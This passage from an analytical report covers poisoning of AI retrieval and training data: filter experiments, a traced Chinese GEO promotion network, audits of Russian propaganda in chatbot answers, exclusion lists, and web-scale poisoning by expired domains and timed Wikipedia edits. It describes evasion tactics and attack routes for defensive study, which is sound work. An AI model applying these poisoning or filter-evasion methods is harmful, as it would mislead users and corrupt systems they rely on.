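CleanBase, GuardRAG and CoordGuard use only the content of documents and its similarity to other documents or to the question. They don't check who published a document, who owns the domain or when the page appeared. The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) lists filters that screen documents as they enter a collection, and these don't use that information either. They look for unusual wording, unusual position among the document vectors, retrieval for too many questions and similarity to other documents. The experiments therefore test only some of the methods that platforms use to detect coordinated behavior. Jin and colleagues themselves suggest adapting methods for finding fake accounts on social networks.

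In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) tested how much timing can help detect poisoned documents. They planted ten documents for each target question, none of which looked unusual on its own. These took all ten places in the retrieved set, and the model repeated the planted claim for 88% of the questions. Filters that compared newly arrived documents caught tight groups, but an attacker could spread the documents out a little and still hold an average of 4.5 of the ten places.

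Pathak and Sharma argue that no filter can solve this using only the new documents and a fixed set of sample questions. They compare a batch of planted documents with a legitimate upload on one narrow topic. For any such filter,

recall − false-positive rate ≤ TV(*A*, *B*)

where recall is the share of planted batches that the filter catches and TV is the total variation distance between planted batches *A* and legitimate ones *B*. It is the largest difference that any test could find in how often the two trigger an alarm. If planted and legitimate batches look the same, the distance is zero, and the filter flags both equally often.

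To see how close to zero the distance is in practice, Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier on every such signal they could calculate. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught only 4.2% of attacks. The comparison was demanding because they made the legitimate uploads by moving the vectors of real documents to places where an attacker would put planted ones. When the real documents were left in their natural positions, the classifier separated them from the attacks perfectly. The impossibility result is mathematically sound, but how often it matters depends on how often real publishers upload documents whose vectors fall where an attacker's would.

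They then built a detector that also uses the system's records. It checks how many of the retrieved documents are recent and how many different questions retrieve the same group of new documents. A legitimate upload on a new topic is retrieved for many questions, whereas a planted group is retrieved for almost none except its target. In a test with 300 attacks and 300 legitimate uploads, the detector caught every attack at a 1% false-positive rate.

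Unlike platforms' checks for synchrony, the detector doesn't test whether separate publishers repeatedly act together. It could also mistake a genuine page on an obscure subject for an attack if only one person asks about it. Pathak and Sharma also list evasion methods that they did not test. An attacker could target a popular question, wait until the documents are no longer recent, or send fake questions to simulate demand.

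Information about publishers is harder to test with planted documents, because the researchers have to invent the publishers too. Kumar and Sahaym gave each source a trust score based on its past record. But in their collections, a document's source label alone revealed whether it was planted, so they don't count the results as evidence that the method works. A realistic test would need planted documents on old domains with a good record and genuine documents on new domains with no record.

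A stricter approach is to accept only documents from an approved list. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested this in a system that answers questions about building regulations. A filter that excluded any document whose digital fingerprint was not on the list was the most effective defense tested. But it also excludes genuine new amendments that are not yet on the list, and these are often what users most need.

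LightRAG, the retrieval software in that test, writes short descriptions of the people, things and relationships in each document when it builds its index. The filter blocked the text of unapproved documents but not these descriptions, and every attack that still succeeded came through them. A source filter must therefore either exclude documents before they are indexed or also remove everything the index has derived from them.

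## A paid promotion network traced from accounts to AI answers

In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a commercial network that was already publishing, rather than publishers invented for a test. They bought articles from a Chinese GEO vendor, traced other accounts that promoted the same clients, and measured how often nine AI assistants cited the network's articles. The study applies account clustering and checks for cross-posting and synchrony to sources that assistants use.

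The vendor sells placements, which are articles promoting a paying client on accounts the vendor controls. Only some GEO providers work this way. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) surveyed 13 providers and found that 11 advertised writing or rewriting content, but only three advertised spreading it across content platforms or media sites.

Tang and colleagues searched three platforms where companies and individuals can publish articles: Bilibili (best known for video), Baidu's Baijiahao and Qihoo 360's 360kuai. Baidu and Qihoo 360 also run AI assistants that retrieve what people publish on their platforms.

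### Following the clients' names

Nobody outside the trade had a list of the network's accounts. Tang and colleagues therefore ordered two articles promoting a company that doesn't exist. One appeared on Bilibili and the other on 360kuai, and the accounts that published them were the only ones known for certain to carry paid placements. A program called GEOHunter then looked for more accounts by repeating four steps:

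1. It collects an account's articles, and a language model picks out possible client names from the titles.
2. It keeps a name only if the articles are promoting that particular company or product and ordinary writers rarely mention it. This excludes well-known brands.
3. It searches the platform for the name and records every account that has used it in a title.
4. It accepts an account into the network if the account has published since the start of 2025 and shows at least one of three signals. It can then search that account's titles for more clients.

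The three signals are:

- **Several clients.** The account has posted about at least two of the clients.
- **Copied titles.** Another account has used the same title, or a similar one, for the same client. Two titles are similar if their sets of four-character strings have a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.5.
- **Same-day bursts.** The account has posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

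One signal is enough, so an account that covers a liver pill and a brand of cat food would qualify even if it never copied a title or posted at the same time as another account. Google's video spam system was stricter because it targeted only clusters that failed both a coordination test and a content test.

GEOHunter found 11,680 accounts and accepted 3,755 of them. Tang and colleagues estimate that it reached about 66% of the network accounts that a name search could find on Bilibili, 74% on Baijiahao and 90% on 360kuai. They collected articles from 2,016 accounts and excluded 31 genuine news outlets. The remaining 1,985 accounts had published about 733,000 articles, of which 466,357 were classified as placements.

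That last figure is an estimate because only 11% of the placements name an identified client in the title. The others were classified by the title's wording, a text classifier or the account's history. A human annotator agreed with the labels on 89% of 153 Bilibili articles, but agreement beyond chance was only moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect).

Almost all the promotion was for ordinary goods and services, including skincare, bicycles, private hospitals and loans. The accounts often had names that suggested a news outlet or an expert, but the median account on Bilibili had nine followers. Such an account's articles would have reached few people unless a search engine or an assistant found them. Among the Bilibili accounts studied most closely, 68% published a placement as their first article, and 96% had published one within 90 days of that article.

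### How accurate the rule was

To check the acceptance rule, an annotator read the complete article lists of 72 Bilibili accounts without seeing which signals the accounts showed. The annotator judged that 65 belonged to the network and seven did not. GEOHunter had accepted 60 of the 65 and five of the other seven, so its precision and recall were both 60 out of 65, or 92.3%.

But accepting all 72 accounts would have given a precision of 90.3% and a recall of 100%. The rule's false-positive rate was 71% (five out of seven), though seven accounts are too few to estimate this rate well, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 92%. The high precision therefore came mostly from the search for obscure client names, which had already excluded most ordinary accounts. The same three signals could have much lower precision if applied to a whole platform.

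The recall figure is also uncertain because the sample contained only seven accounts that the rule had rejected, and five of those belonged to the network. Across Bilibili, the rule rejected 1,177 accounts that had been active since 2025. If many of these were also network accounts, the true recall is well below 92%.

The accounts may also belong to more than one network, because a client can hire two agencies, and tracing the client's name would lead to both agencies' accounts. Tang and colleagues describe a single operation but acknowledge that their evidence of coordinated publishing does not identify who ran the accounts.

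### Evidence of coordination

The timing of the accounts' posts provides stronger evidence. For each client, Tang and colleagues calculated how often another account posted about the client in the same weeks as a given account. They compared this with a null model that preserves each account's posting rhythm but shifts its whole calendar by a random number of weeks, with weeks that run off the end returning to the start. For example, a three-week shift would move an account's posts from weeks 1, 2 and 5 to weeks 4, 5 and 8.

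On Bilibili, the median client's overlap was 61.5%, compared with 29.4% in the shifted data. The overlap was significantly higher than chance for 98 of 175 clients, when chance alone would produce about nine. Correcting for the number of clients tested reduced the 98 to 84. Tang and colleagues also repeated the test without accounts accepted only because of same-day bursts, since including them could have made the result circular. The overlap was still significantly higher than chance for 101 of 174 clients.

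The pattern was weaker on other platforms. After the same correction, 16 of 106 clients passed the test on Baijiahao and none of 124 did on 360kuai. The test's null model also doesn't account for outside events. A shopping festival could lead unconnected writers to cover the same brand in the same week, and the test would count that as coordination.

The copying between platforms would be harder to explain that way. Tang and colleagues identified 363 pairs of accounts on different platforms that shared at least five identical titles, excluding short or widely used ones. The median delay between the two copies was 32 minutes. When they instead drew each copy's date at random from the dates of the client's other placements on that platform, the median delay was 282 days. They had selected the pairs by title without considering timing, so the short delays are additional evidence. One pair shared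 737 titles and published 99% of them within an hour of each other. A daily crawl of independent websites would miss delays this short.

### From accounts to citations

A second program, GEOProbe, asked nine assistants questions like those in the placements' titles, such as which road-bike brand is best. Most assistants answered ten questions three times each in October 2026. One question asked for a good GEO vendor and had no single client, so Tang and colleagues analyzed it separately. For the other nine questions, the assistants cited 1,580 different pages that could still be retrieved. Whether a page counts as the network's depends on which of three definitions is used:

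- **Strict.** A network account is the page's author. This covers 4.5% of the pages.
- **Extended.** This adds pages elsewhere whose title closely matches a network article for the same client, or whose byline names a network account. The share rises to 7.2%.
- **Broad.** This adds any page that names the client, including independent news and reviews, and raises the share to 20%.

The strict share misses copies on other sites, while the broad share includes legitimate coverage. Even the strict share includes some pages that a filter should probably keep, since nine of its roughly 71 pages had a genuine news outlet as their author. Without such pages and a few accidental byline matches, the strict and extended shares fall to 3.9% and 5.8%.

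| Assistant | Strict | Extended | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% |
| Metaso | 5% | 8% | 25% |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 0% | 2% | 15% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 5% | 13% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% |

Wenxin took 27% of its citations from Baijiahao, which its parent company runs, and Metaso took 13% from Bilibili. The other assistants rarely cited the three platforms and mostly reached the network's material through copies on news portals and aggregators. A filter that blocked only the known accounts would therefore have removed nearly a fifth of Wenxin's citations but almost none of those in ChatGPT, Yuanbao, Google AI Mode or DeepSeek.

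The figures for ChatGPT and Gemini may not apply to the current products. Tang and colleagues queried GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash through APIs, and these models are much older than those now available. The researchers also sent all their questions from the United States, and could not test ByteDance's Doubao because it blocks access from outside mainland China.

### Whether the placements changed the answers

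Tang and colleagues tested whether assistants recommended the network's clients, because a citation doesn't show that a placement influenced the answer. They chose 14 clients with long campaigns and asked one question about each client's product category. Eight assistants gave 334 usable answers, naming the client in 52% of them and the category's leading brand in 68%.

The small brands did nearly as well as market leaders, but this isn't strong evidence that placements work because it doesn't show how often the assistants would have named the clients without them. Estimating that would require similar small brands that had bought no placements, or answers from before each campaign began. All 14 clients had also bought sustained promotion, and some had independent coverage.

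The number of placements didn't explain why the answers named some clients more often than others. In five categories, including exam preparation, the answers named the client at least 79% of the time, and in four others, including cat food, at most 17%. Fourteen clients are too few to rule out a moderate relationship with the number of placements, but a separate test of 40 more clients, with one question per client on three assistants, also found no relationship (a correlation of −0.002). More articles may add little once there are enough for an assistant to find one. In the poisoning experiments by Li and colleagues, the first planted passage also had most of the effect.

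Citations were more closely related to recommendations. In the first set of questions, answers named the client 59% of the time when at least one cited page named it and 15% of the time when none did. The citations may have caused this difference, but a well-known brand would tend to appear in both the pages and the answers anyway.

One bicycle campaign shows why influence is hard to trace. Between June 2024 and September 2026, 188 accounts published 1,185 placements naming the client's brand. Many described a traditional hierarchy of bicycle makers, "one king and four queens", with the client as king. Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three answers. One cited only PCauto, a site that GEOHunter had not searched. The other cited both a PCauto article and a page from a network account. The two pages shared a 2,630-character passage, but Tang and colleagues couldn't tell which had copied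 the other. Google AI Overviews named a rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

Independent information sometimes limited the network's influence. When Tang and colleagues asked whether a stock-advice company was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned its regulatory penalty, although a fifth of the answers cited a network article defending the company. But when they asked about GEO vendors, 21 of 25 answers recommended at least one vendor that the network promoted.

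### The March 2026 broadcast and its aftermath

A Chinese television program showed more directly that placements can work. On March 15, 2026, China Central Television's annual consumer-rights show featured the Apollo-9, a smartwatch that didn't exist. According to China Media Project (2026), an industry insider promoted it using the Liqing GEO Optimization System, software sold openly on a Chinese shopping site. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) reports that the insider generated more than ten fake articles and that two AI models ranked the product highly within days. No one else had written about the watch, so the recommendations must have come from the planted material. However, this was a single staged case, and most of the network's clients are real companies that other people may also write about.

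The Cyberspace Administration of China began a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI on April 30. The agency treats malicious marketing through GEO as a form of data poisoning in its notice, translated in GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action*. It also criticizes AI services for not checking cited sources against one another, though such checks would help only if the sources were independent.

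In July, the regulator reported removing more than six million items and acting against 26,000 accounts, but these totals cover every kind of violation in the campaign's first phase. The regulator also said DeepSeek had added anomaly detection to its data collection, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). In October, DeepSeek announced that its new search service would filter out GEO manipulation. *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信* (2026), a column on the news site China.com, cautions that an announced filter can't necessarily recognize all manipulation.

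The trade continued, and in June Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) found that the publicity had made more people aware of GEO. Vendors that used to promise to influence AI answers now more often offered "source management" or more accurate brand recognition.

The network's articles changed similarly. The broadcast had used ranked lists as its main example. On Bilibili, titles promising a ranking fell from 50% of placements in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles posing a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. A filter that looked for rankings would have caught a much smaller share of placements within a year.

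The bicycle brand's campaign kept publishing rankings until the end of August, then changed within days. In September, 71 of its 80 placements took other forms. Many described rankings or AI answers as misleading, then gave the brand's "real" position. Tang and colleagues note that this coincided with a September 2 bulletin from the regulator, which they say named GEO. The regulator actually named GEO in its April notice. The September bulletin concerned false information, impersonation, harm to minors and other abuses, as Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) describes. It did not mention GEO, so it is a less likely explanation for the change.

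Tang and colleagues conclude that coordination is a more lasting signal than wording. Their evidence is indirect because they report synchrony for the whole period instead of comparing the months before and after the broadcast. But the number of Bilibili accounts publishing placements each month did not fall, and 16 of the 27 accounts that posted the bicycle brand's new titles had posted its rankings in August.

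### What a filter could use

Tang and colleagues advise assistant providers to treat pages from one coordinated cluster as dependent evidence, for example by merging near-identical titles and copies on different sites before the model writes its answer. They also recommend considering the history of the account that published a page, not just the reputation of the platform.

Merging pages with near-identical titles would catch only part of the network. Only 14% of the placements examined had a near-identical title on another account, and the bicycle campaign used 716 different titles. Grouping pages by account could merge articles that share only a publisher, but it would miss copies on sites the filter had not mapped. A provider would probably need to identify the accounts first and then search other sites for their text. Merging would also do little in a data void like the Apollo-9's.

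Coordination alone is a weak reason to go further and remove content. Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi, competition-law researchers at Nankai University, argue in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (2026) that GEO isn't unlawful in itself and that repeated publication doesn't prove a violation. In their view, that depends on whether the content is true, whether readers can tell it is advertising and whether it misleads them. Tang and colleagues did not measure how many of the placements were false. They rely on the Chinese rule that advertising must be identifiable, which makes an unlabeled promotion covert advertising even if it is accurate. A filter based on that rule would need to check for disclosure as well as coordination.

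No one has tested how the answers would change if a filter removed the network's pages. The assistants would presumably cite other pages instead, and those might not be independent either. Among the cited pages that did not name the client and had no other known link to the network, 49% had titles that were product rankings or questions about which product to buy. Some of these were probably ordinary reviews, but others may have come from vendors that GEOHunter did not find.

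## Audits of state propaganda in AI answers, and source exclusion lists

The GEO vendor's clients mostly sold ordinary goods and services, but governments also have reasons to want their claims in AI answers. Much of the research on this concerns Russia, especially the Pravda network, whose websites gave rise to the term "LLM grooming". Several organizations have tested assistants with questions based on state propaganda, and the share of answers that repeated it ranged from 5% to about 70%.

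### The Pravda network

According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the French agency Viginum documented the Pravda network in its report *Portal Kombat* and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. In March 2025, DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* described hundreds of sites that had spread pro-Kremlin content since 2014. The sites had targeted more than 80 countries and regions and relied heavily on machine translation.

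All of the Pravda network's material comes from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counted 150 sites in the network in March 2025, of which about 40 targeted Ukraine and 70 targeted the rest of Europe. NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) put the total at more than 200 by December.

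The usual estimate of the network's output is 3.6 million articles a year, which Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) credits to the American Sunlight Project. NewsGuard says the network published an average of about 18,000 articles on each of its false claims. That is close to 3.6 million divided by the 207 false claims NewsGuard had identified, so NewsGuard seems to have assumed that every article repeats one of them. The real average is probably much lower, because the network copies whole news feeds, which include a lot of routine news.

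Few people visit the sites directly. The Decoder reports that most pages get fewer than 1,000 visitors a month, although readers also reach the network through links on Wikipedia and X. The small audience fits the theory that the sites are meant for machines, but an automated network costs little to run, so its operators might keep it going with few readers for other reasons.

Pravda should be easy for a coordination detector to catch, since its sites look alike and copy the same sources. It is harder to tell whether removing them would improve assistants' answers.

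### Six audits

NewsGuard's March 2025 audit was the first to attract wide attention. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested some of NewsGuard's prompts again, along with their own. In *Talking points* (2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas counted citations of Russian state sources rather than counting false claims.

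Three more audits appeared in 2026. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports on a test by the British think tank Demos. The test used claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organization that Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner paramilitary group, founded in 2021. The EU and the United States have sanctioned the foundation. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a joint experiment with NewsGuard. For the last of the six audits, *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index deliberately chose topics that Kremlin-aligned sites covered and mainstream media largely did not.

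| Audit | Assistants | Prompts | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Ten chatbots | Questions about 15 false stories from Pravda | Repeated, debunked or inconclusive | 33.5% repeated, 48.2% debunked, 18.2% inconclusive |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2 | 13 prompts, each put to every chatbot eight times | Supported the false claim; cited Pravda | 5% supported it, 8% cited Pravda |
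| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok | 15 questions about the war in Ukraine, in five languages | Cited a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
| Demos, July 2026 | One model each from Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI | 50 claims from ten articles, in three languages | Served the propaganda, omitted the source's background, or rejected the claim | 16.6%, 30.9% and 52% |
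| NPR, August 2026 | Six chatbots and the AI summaries of three search engines | 30 questions about 15 false claims from Russia, China and Iran | Debunked, muddled or failed | Chatbots debunked about three-quarters; summaries a smaller majority |
| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large | Questions on data-void topics, with 128 scored answers per model | Repeated the claim, with or without a warning | 70% for Claude, 71% for Mistral |

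NPR also compared the AI answers with ordinary search results. It counted an AI answer as a failure if it did nothing to challenge the false claim, and a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page of results repeated the claim. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, while AI summaries failed more often. Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the claims most of the time. Chatbots and search engines pointed to state-controlled or state-aligned sites at similar rates, so the chatbots' advantage probably came from how they used their sources rather than from which sources they found.

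### Why the figures differ

The choice of prompts has the largest effect. Alyukov and colleagues used three prompts about widely debunked claims, five adapted from NewsGuard and five that closely matched obscure Pravda stories. None of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims cited Pravda, compared with 14 of 160 for the NewsGuard prompts and 20 of 160 for the obscure stories. Almost all these citations came from Copilot. It gave 80 answers to the NewsGuard and obscure-story prompts, so it must have cited Pravda in about 40% of them, compared with 8% of answers overall.

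A question's wording, as well as its topic, affects how often AI answers cite Russian state-attributed sources. Maristany de las Casas found such sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones, and 24% of answers to questions that demanded evidence for a fixed opinion, such as a supposed journalist's request for a list of Ukrainian war crimes.

The evidence is mixed on whether the language of a question matters. Maristany de las Casas found little difference among English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. But in Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* (2026), the search results behind 14 of 98 Russian-language answers included Russian state or state-linked media, while those behind the matching English answers never did. The NPR experiment used only English, so it could have missed such a difference.

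Prompt choice doesn't fully explain the gap between NewsGuard's 33.5% and the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found. Only 21 of the 416 answers in their study supported a false claim. Even if all 21 came from the NewsGuard prompts, the rate for those prompts would be 13%. The chatbots, the selection of prompts and the scoring also differed. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard did not publish its full prompts or scoring rules, and that its count included some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. NewsGuard's results do list debunks separately, but outsiders can't check how it classified each answer.

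The Global Disinformation Index's figure is high largely because of how it scored answers. When the researchers asked whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defense. It also said that every report it had found came from Russian state media and that it could find no independent confirmation. This is a good answer, but the scoring method counts it as repeating the claim.

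The Global Disinformation Index found that when the models repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true 28% of the time and Mistral 48%. Multiplying these shares by the overall repetition rates shows that Claude presented a claim as true in about 20% of all its answers and Mistral in about 34%. These figures are better measures of the harm to a reader than the overall repetition rates, which are almost identical for the two models.

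Answers can also vary by chance. Mistral answered the question about Volnoye eight times, and its answers ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to presenting it as fact. An audit that used only one answer per question would have missed this variation.

The two models may not represent assistants in general. In a June 2026 benchmark of 60 models by the Institute of the Estonian Language, Claude models took the top places and Mistral's came in the bottom third, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*. A Claude model graded the answers, and this may have biased the results toward Claude models, but disinformation experts validated the grading. The Demos results may be less relevant to current products, because OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that it had retired the tested model and had offered it only to developers.

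The audits are useful for showing which kinds of question lead to propaganda in AI answers. Their percentages don't estimate how often ordinary users encounter it, because that would require a representative sample of real questions, which only the AI companies have.

### Grooming or a data void

One explanation for these failures is that Russia floods the web to influence AI, and that this works. There is good evidence of the intent. John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow whom NewsGuard links to Russian disinformation campaigns, told a conference there that more diverse information has more influence on training and "the future AI". The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* quotes leaked documents that describe a plan to build "an alternative information ecosystem" that would affect the information AI systems later have about the war.

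The other explanation is that assistants repeat propaganda when they find little else on a topic, a situation known as a data void. Alyukov and colleagues favor this because successful grooming should produce Pravda citations across many kinds of question, but they found such citations only for narrow questions.

That test doesn't rule out grooming. An operator could succeed by publishing on topics nobody else covers, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids artificially. Any invented event starts as a data void, since no honest reporter has a reason to write about it until the story spreads. The Apollo-9 smartwatch is an example. Both explanations can be true of the same answer, because grooming describes the publisher's purpose and a data void describes why the retriever found the page. Riddle, a publication about Russia, also concluded that NewsGuard's findings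 are compatible with those of Alyukov and colleagues.

The audits suggest that publishing thousands of articles about a claim instead of one does little to make AI assistants repeat it where other coverage exists. Only two links in the 300 answers that Maristany de las Casas collected led to Pravda, despite its enormous output. But a working paper by Morgan Wack and others, described by NPR, found that AI tools were wrong more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce, so the number of bad sources may still matter when little contradicts them.

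Testers could check whether a network's pages caused a wrong answer by asking the same questions before and after the network publishes, or by removing its pages from the search results. Asking with web search turned off would help show whether the error came from retrieval or training. Without such comparisons, testers can easily blame planted material for errors that have other causes. For *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026) asked chatbots whether internationally renowned artists had criticized Armenia's prime minister, after fake videos showed two rock stars doing so. Eleven of 24 answers were a confident yes. But one of the eleven named Serj Tankian, who was not one of the two stars in the videos, so that answer may have been wrong for an unrelated reason.

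The two explanations call for different filters. If an operator gains influence through volume, merging Pravda's copies would remove most of that advantage. In a data void, merging does little, so the filter would also have to remove the remaining copy or warn the model that all the reports have one origin. Claude identified the shared origin on its own in its answer about Volnoye, but a coordination detector could supply this warning to a model that doesn't check.

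### Exclusion lists

Google already blocks some websites from Google News and from Discover, its feed of recommended articles, when it links them to coordinated influence operations. The regular bulletins on influence operations that its Threat Analysis Group (TAG) long published are now called Influence Operations Bulletins. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) lists 39 blocked domains, including 15 in a campaign linked to Iran, 13 in one linked to Sudan and eight across four campaigns linked to Russia. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) lists another 45 for April and May, and Google's *TAG Bulletin* (2025) lists 57 blocked in a single action in January 2025.

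These numbers are small compared with the thousands of YouTube channels that Google removes each quarter and the more than 200 sites in the Pravda network. The bulletins also don't name the domains, so an AI company can't copy the list. The blocks they describe don't cover ordinary search results or AI summaries, so a restricted site could still appear there.

The Global Disinformation Index proposes a regularly updated exclusion list for AI assistants and tested a list of 191 sites on Claude. At least one of those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list, and for only one with it. The answers agreed with the false or contested claim about as often in both conditions (10 of 34 in one and 13 of 34 in the other). The sample is too small to rule out a useful effect, but it shows that Claude can still agree with such claims after the listed sites are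 removed.

Mistral presented more claims as true than Claude did, even though Claude read TASS, RT and Sputnik, the main Russian state outlets, during the tests and the researchers never saw Mistral do so. The audit by Alyukov and colleagues also found little overlap between answers that cited Pravda and answers that supported false claims. Gemini gave about two-thirds of the 21 supporting answers, while Copilot provided nearly all the Pravda citations. Only four of the 21 used a Pravda link as evidence, so blocking Pravda could have had little effect on the other 17 unless they had used its material without citing it.

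NewsGuard reports that a system combining two of its own datasets repeated no false claims on 30 prompts, while the ten leading chatbots repeated them 20% of the time. The system used one dataset to restrict its sources to publishers that don't repeatedly publish false claims or belong to foreign influence operations. It used the other to detect known false claims and give the model NewsGuard's rebuttal.

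NewsGuard sells both datasets, and the test doesn't show how much each one contributed. The second may account for most of the success, because it supplied rebuttals of the kind of claims the test used. If so, the success came more from filling the data void than from excluding bad sources. A rebuttal can't be written until someone has noticed and checked the claim, whereas a list of bad publishers can block a new claim immediately.

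AI companies disclose little about which sources they exclude from retrieval. Tests by Reporters Without Borders in June and August 2026 suggest that many did not fully block sanctioned outlets. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok summarized and linked to RT or Sputnik material on request, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). Gemini and Mistral's Vibe at first declined but complied after repeated requests. Only Meta AI refused, which shows that refusing is technically possible. The tests asked directly for an outlet's content, so they don't show how often the assistants draw on it to answer ordinary questions.

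Some providers correct individual failures instead. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions Bing had failed on, Bing stopped generating AI summaries for those questions. This prevents those mistakes but leaves the sources available for other questions.

Maristany de las Casas recommends that AI companies build a shared, regularly updated repository of state-attributed sources, then block those sources or label their ownership. Labeling would preserve legitimate uses, such as asking what Russia's government says about an event. It could also do less harm than blocking when a source is listed by mistake, and the compilers' judgments are open to dispute.

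### What detection would add to a list

A coordination detector could help analysts keep an exclusion list up to date. According to The Decoder, new Pravda domains appear quickly when authorities block the old ones. An analyst may need weeks to find and investigate a replacement. A detector could compare each newly crawled site with the known ones and flag matches in text, page design or publishing pattern. Starting from confirmed members is also easier than searching the whole web for suspicious clusters. GEOHunter started from two accounts and found thousands.

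Detection would also reveal copies of listed outlets' articles on other websites. Alliance for Securing Democracy (2024) found that state-controlled or state-captured outlets in seven countries, including Cambodia, Nigeria and Iran, had republished RT articles word for word. Maristany de las Casas reports that ChatGPT cited one RT article through an Azerbaijani website when asked the same question in Italian, Spanish and German. A list of only RT's own domains would miss this copy, but a text detector could find it and block or label that page without penalizing the whole website. The detector would need some way to distinguish copies from articles that quote RT at length to rebut it.

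A detector of coordinated behavior would add little for sources that act openly or alone. TASS and RT publish under their own names, and analysts already know who owns them. The Foundation to Battle Injustice misled the models by posing as a human rights organization, which takes only one website. Finding out who was behind it took investigation rather than a comparison of posting times. Most of the Russian sources in the audit by Maristany de las Casas were outside the Pravda network, and an up-to-date list of state outlets and known fronts would probably have caught many of them.

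In its bulletins, Google credits DFRLab with leads that supported its blocks on 17 domains in May 2026, and Meta with leads on several others. A detector could produce more such leads, but analysts would still have to decide whether a site that matches a Pravda site is another member of the network, an outlet that republished one article, or a researcher's archive.

A useful experiment would repeat the Global Disinformation Index's comparison under three conditions: no filter, an exclusion list, and the same list plus the copies and related sites that a detector found. It would need far more than 34 answers. If the share of answers that agree with a false claim fell from 30% to 20%, a tester would need roughly 290 independent answers in each condition for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

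## Filtering coordinated material out of training data

Mistakes in filtering training data last longer than mistakes in filtering retrieval, and they are harder to avoid because the filter has to handle far more documents, often without a record of who published them or when. If it deletes a legitimate publisher's pages, the developer can add them in a later round of training, provided someone notices they are missing.

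*K2-V2* (2025) describes an open language model whose developers drew on 99 Common Crawl snapshots and still had 40.21 billion documents after removing exact duplicates. These documents form about 800 quintillion pairs, too many for any detector to compare. The Natural Questions collection that CleanBase scanned has about 15,000 times fewer documents.

Information about publishers is often missing too. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls the provenance of training data "often complex, layered, and opaque". CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus, combines five earlier collections, two of which lack reliable web addresses, according to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*. As a result, about a quarter of its Chinese documents can't be reliably traced to a domain. Dates are also imprecise, since a monthly crawl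 can show when a page first appeared only to within about a month.

### How the concern began

Earlier research had mostly assumed that an outsider could get chosen material into a training dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and found two ways to do it.

Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the images separately. If a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and replace its images. Carlini and colleagues could have bought enough expired domains for $60 to control 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets. A second attack exploits Wikipedia's regular snapshots, which copy articles in a predictable order. An attacker could edit an article just before its turn, and the snapshot would keep the edit even if a volunteer reversed it minutes later.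 The researchers estimated that this could affect up to 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles, though rate limits and bans would probably prevent an attack on that scale.

A dataset's maintainers can defend against image replacement by publishing a digital fingerprint of each original file. But checking files against these fingerprints also rejects images with harmless changes. Of 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the original files.

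Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare against and no editor to reverse bad changes. Carlini and colleagues suggested that developers might trust only material that appears on many websites. As with retrieved sources, this works only if developers can count independent publishers instead of domains, and a coordination detector might help them do that.

### What ordinary cleaning removes

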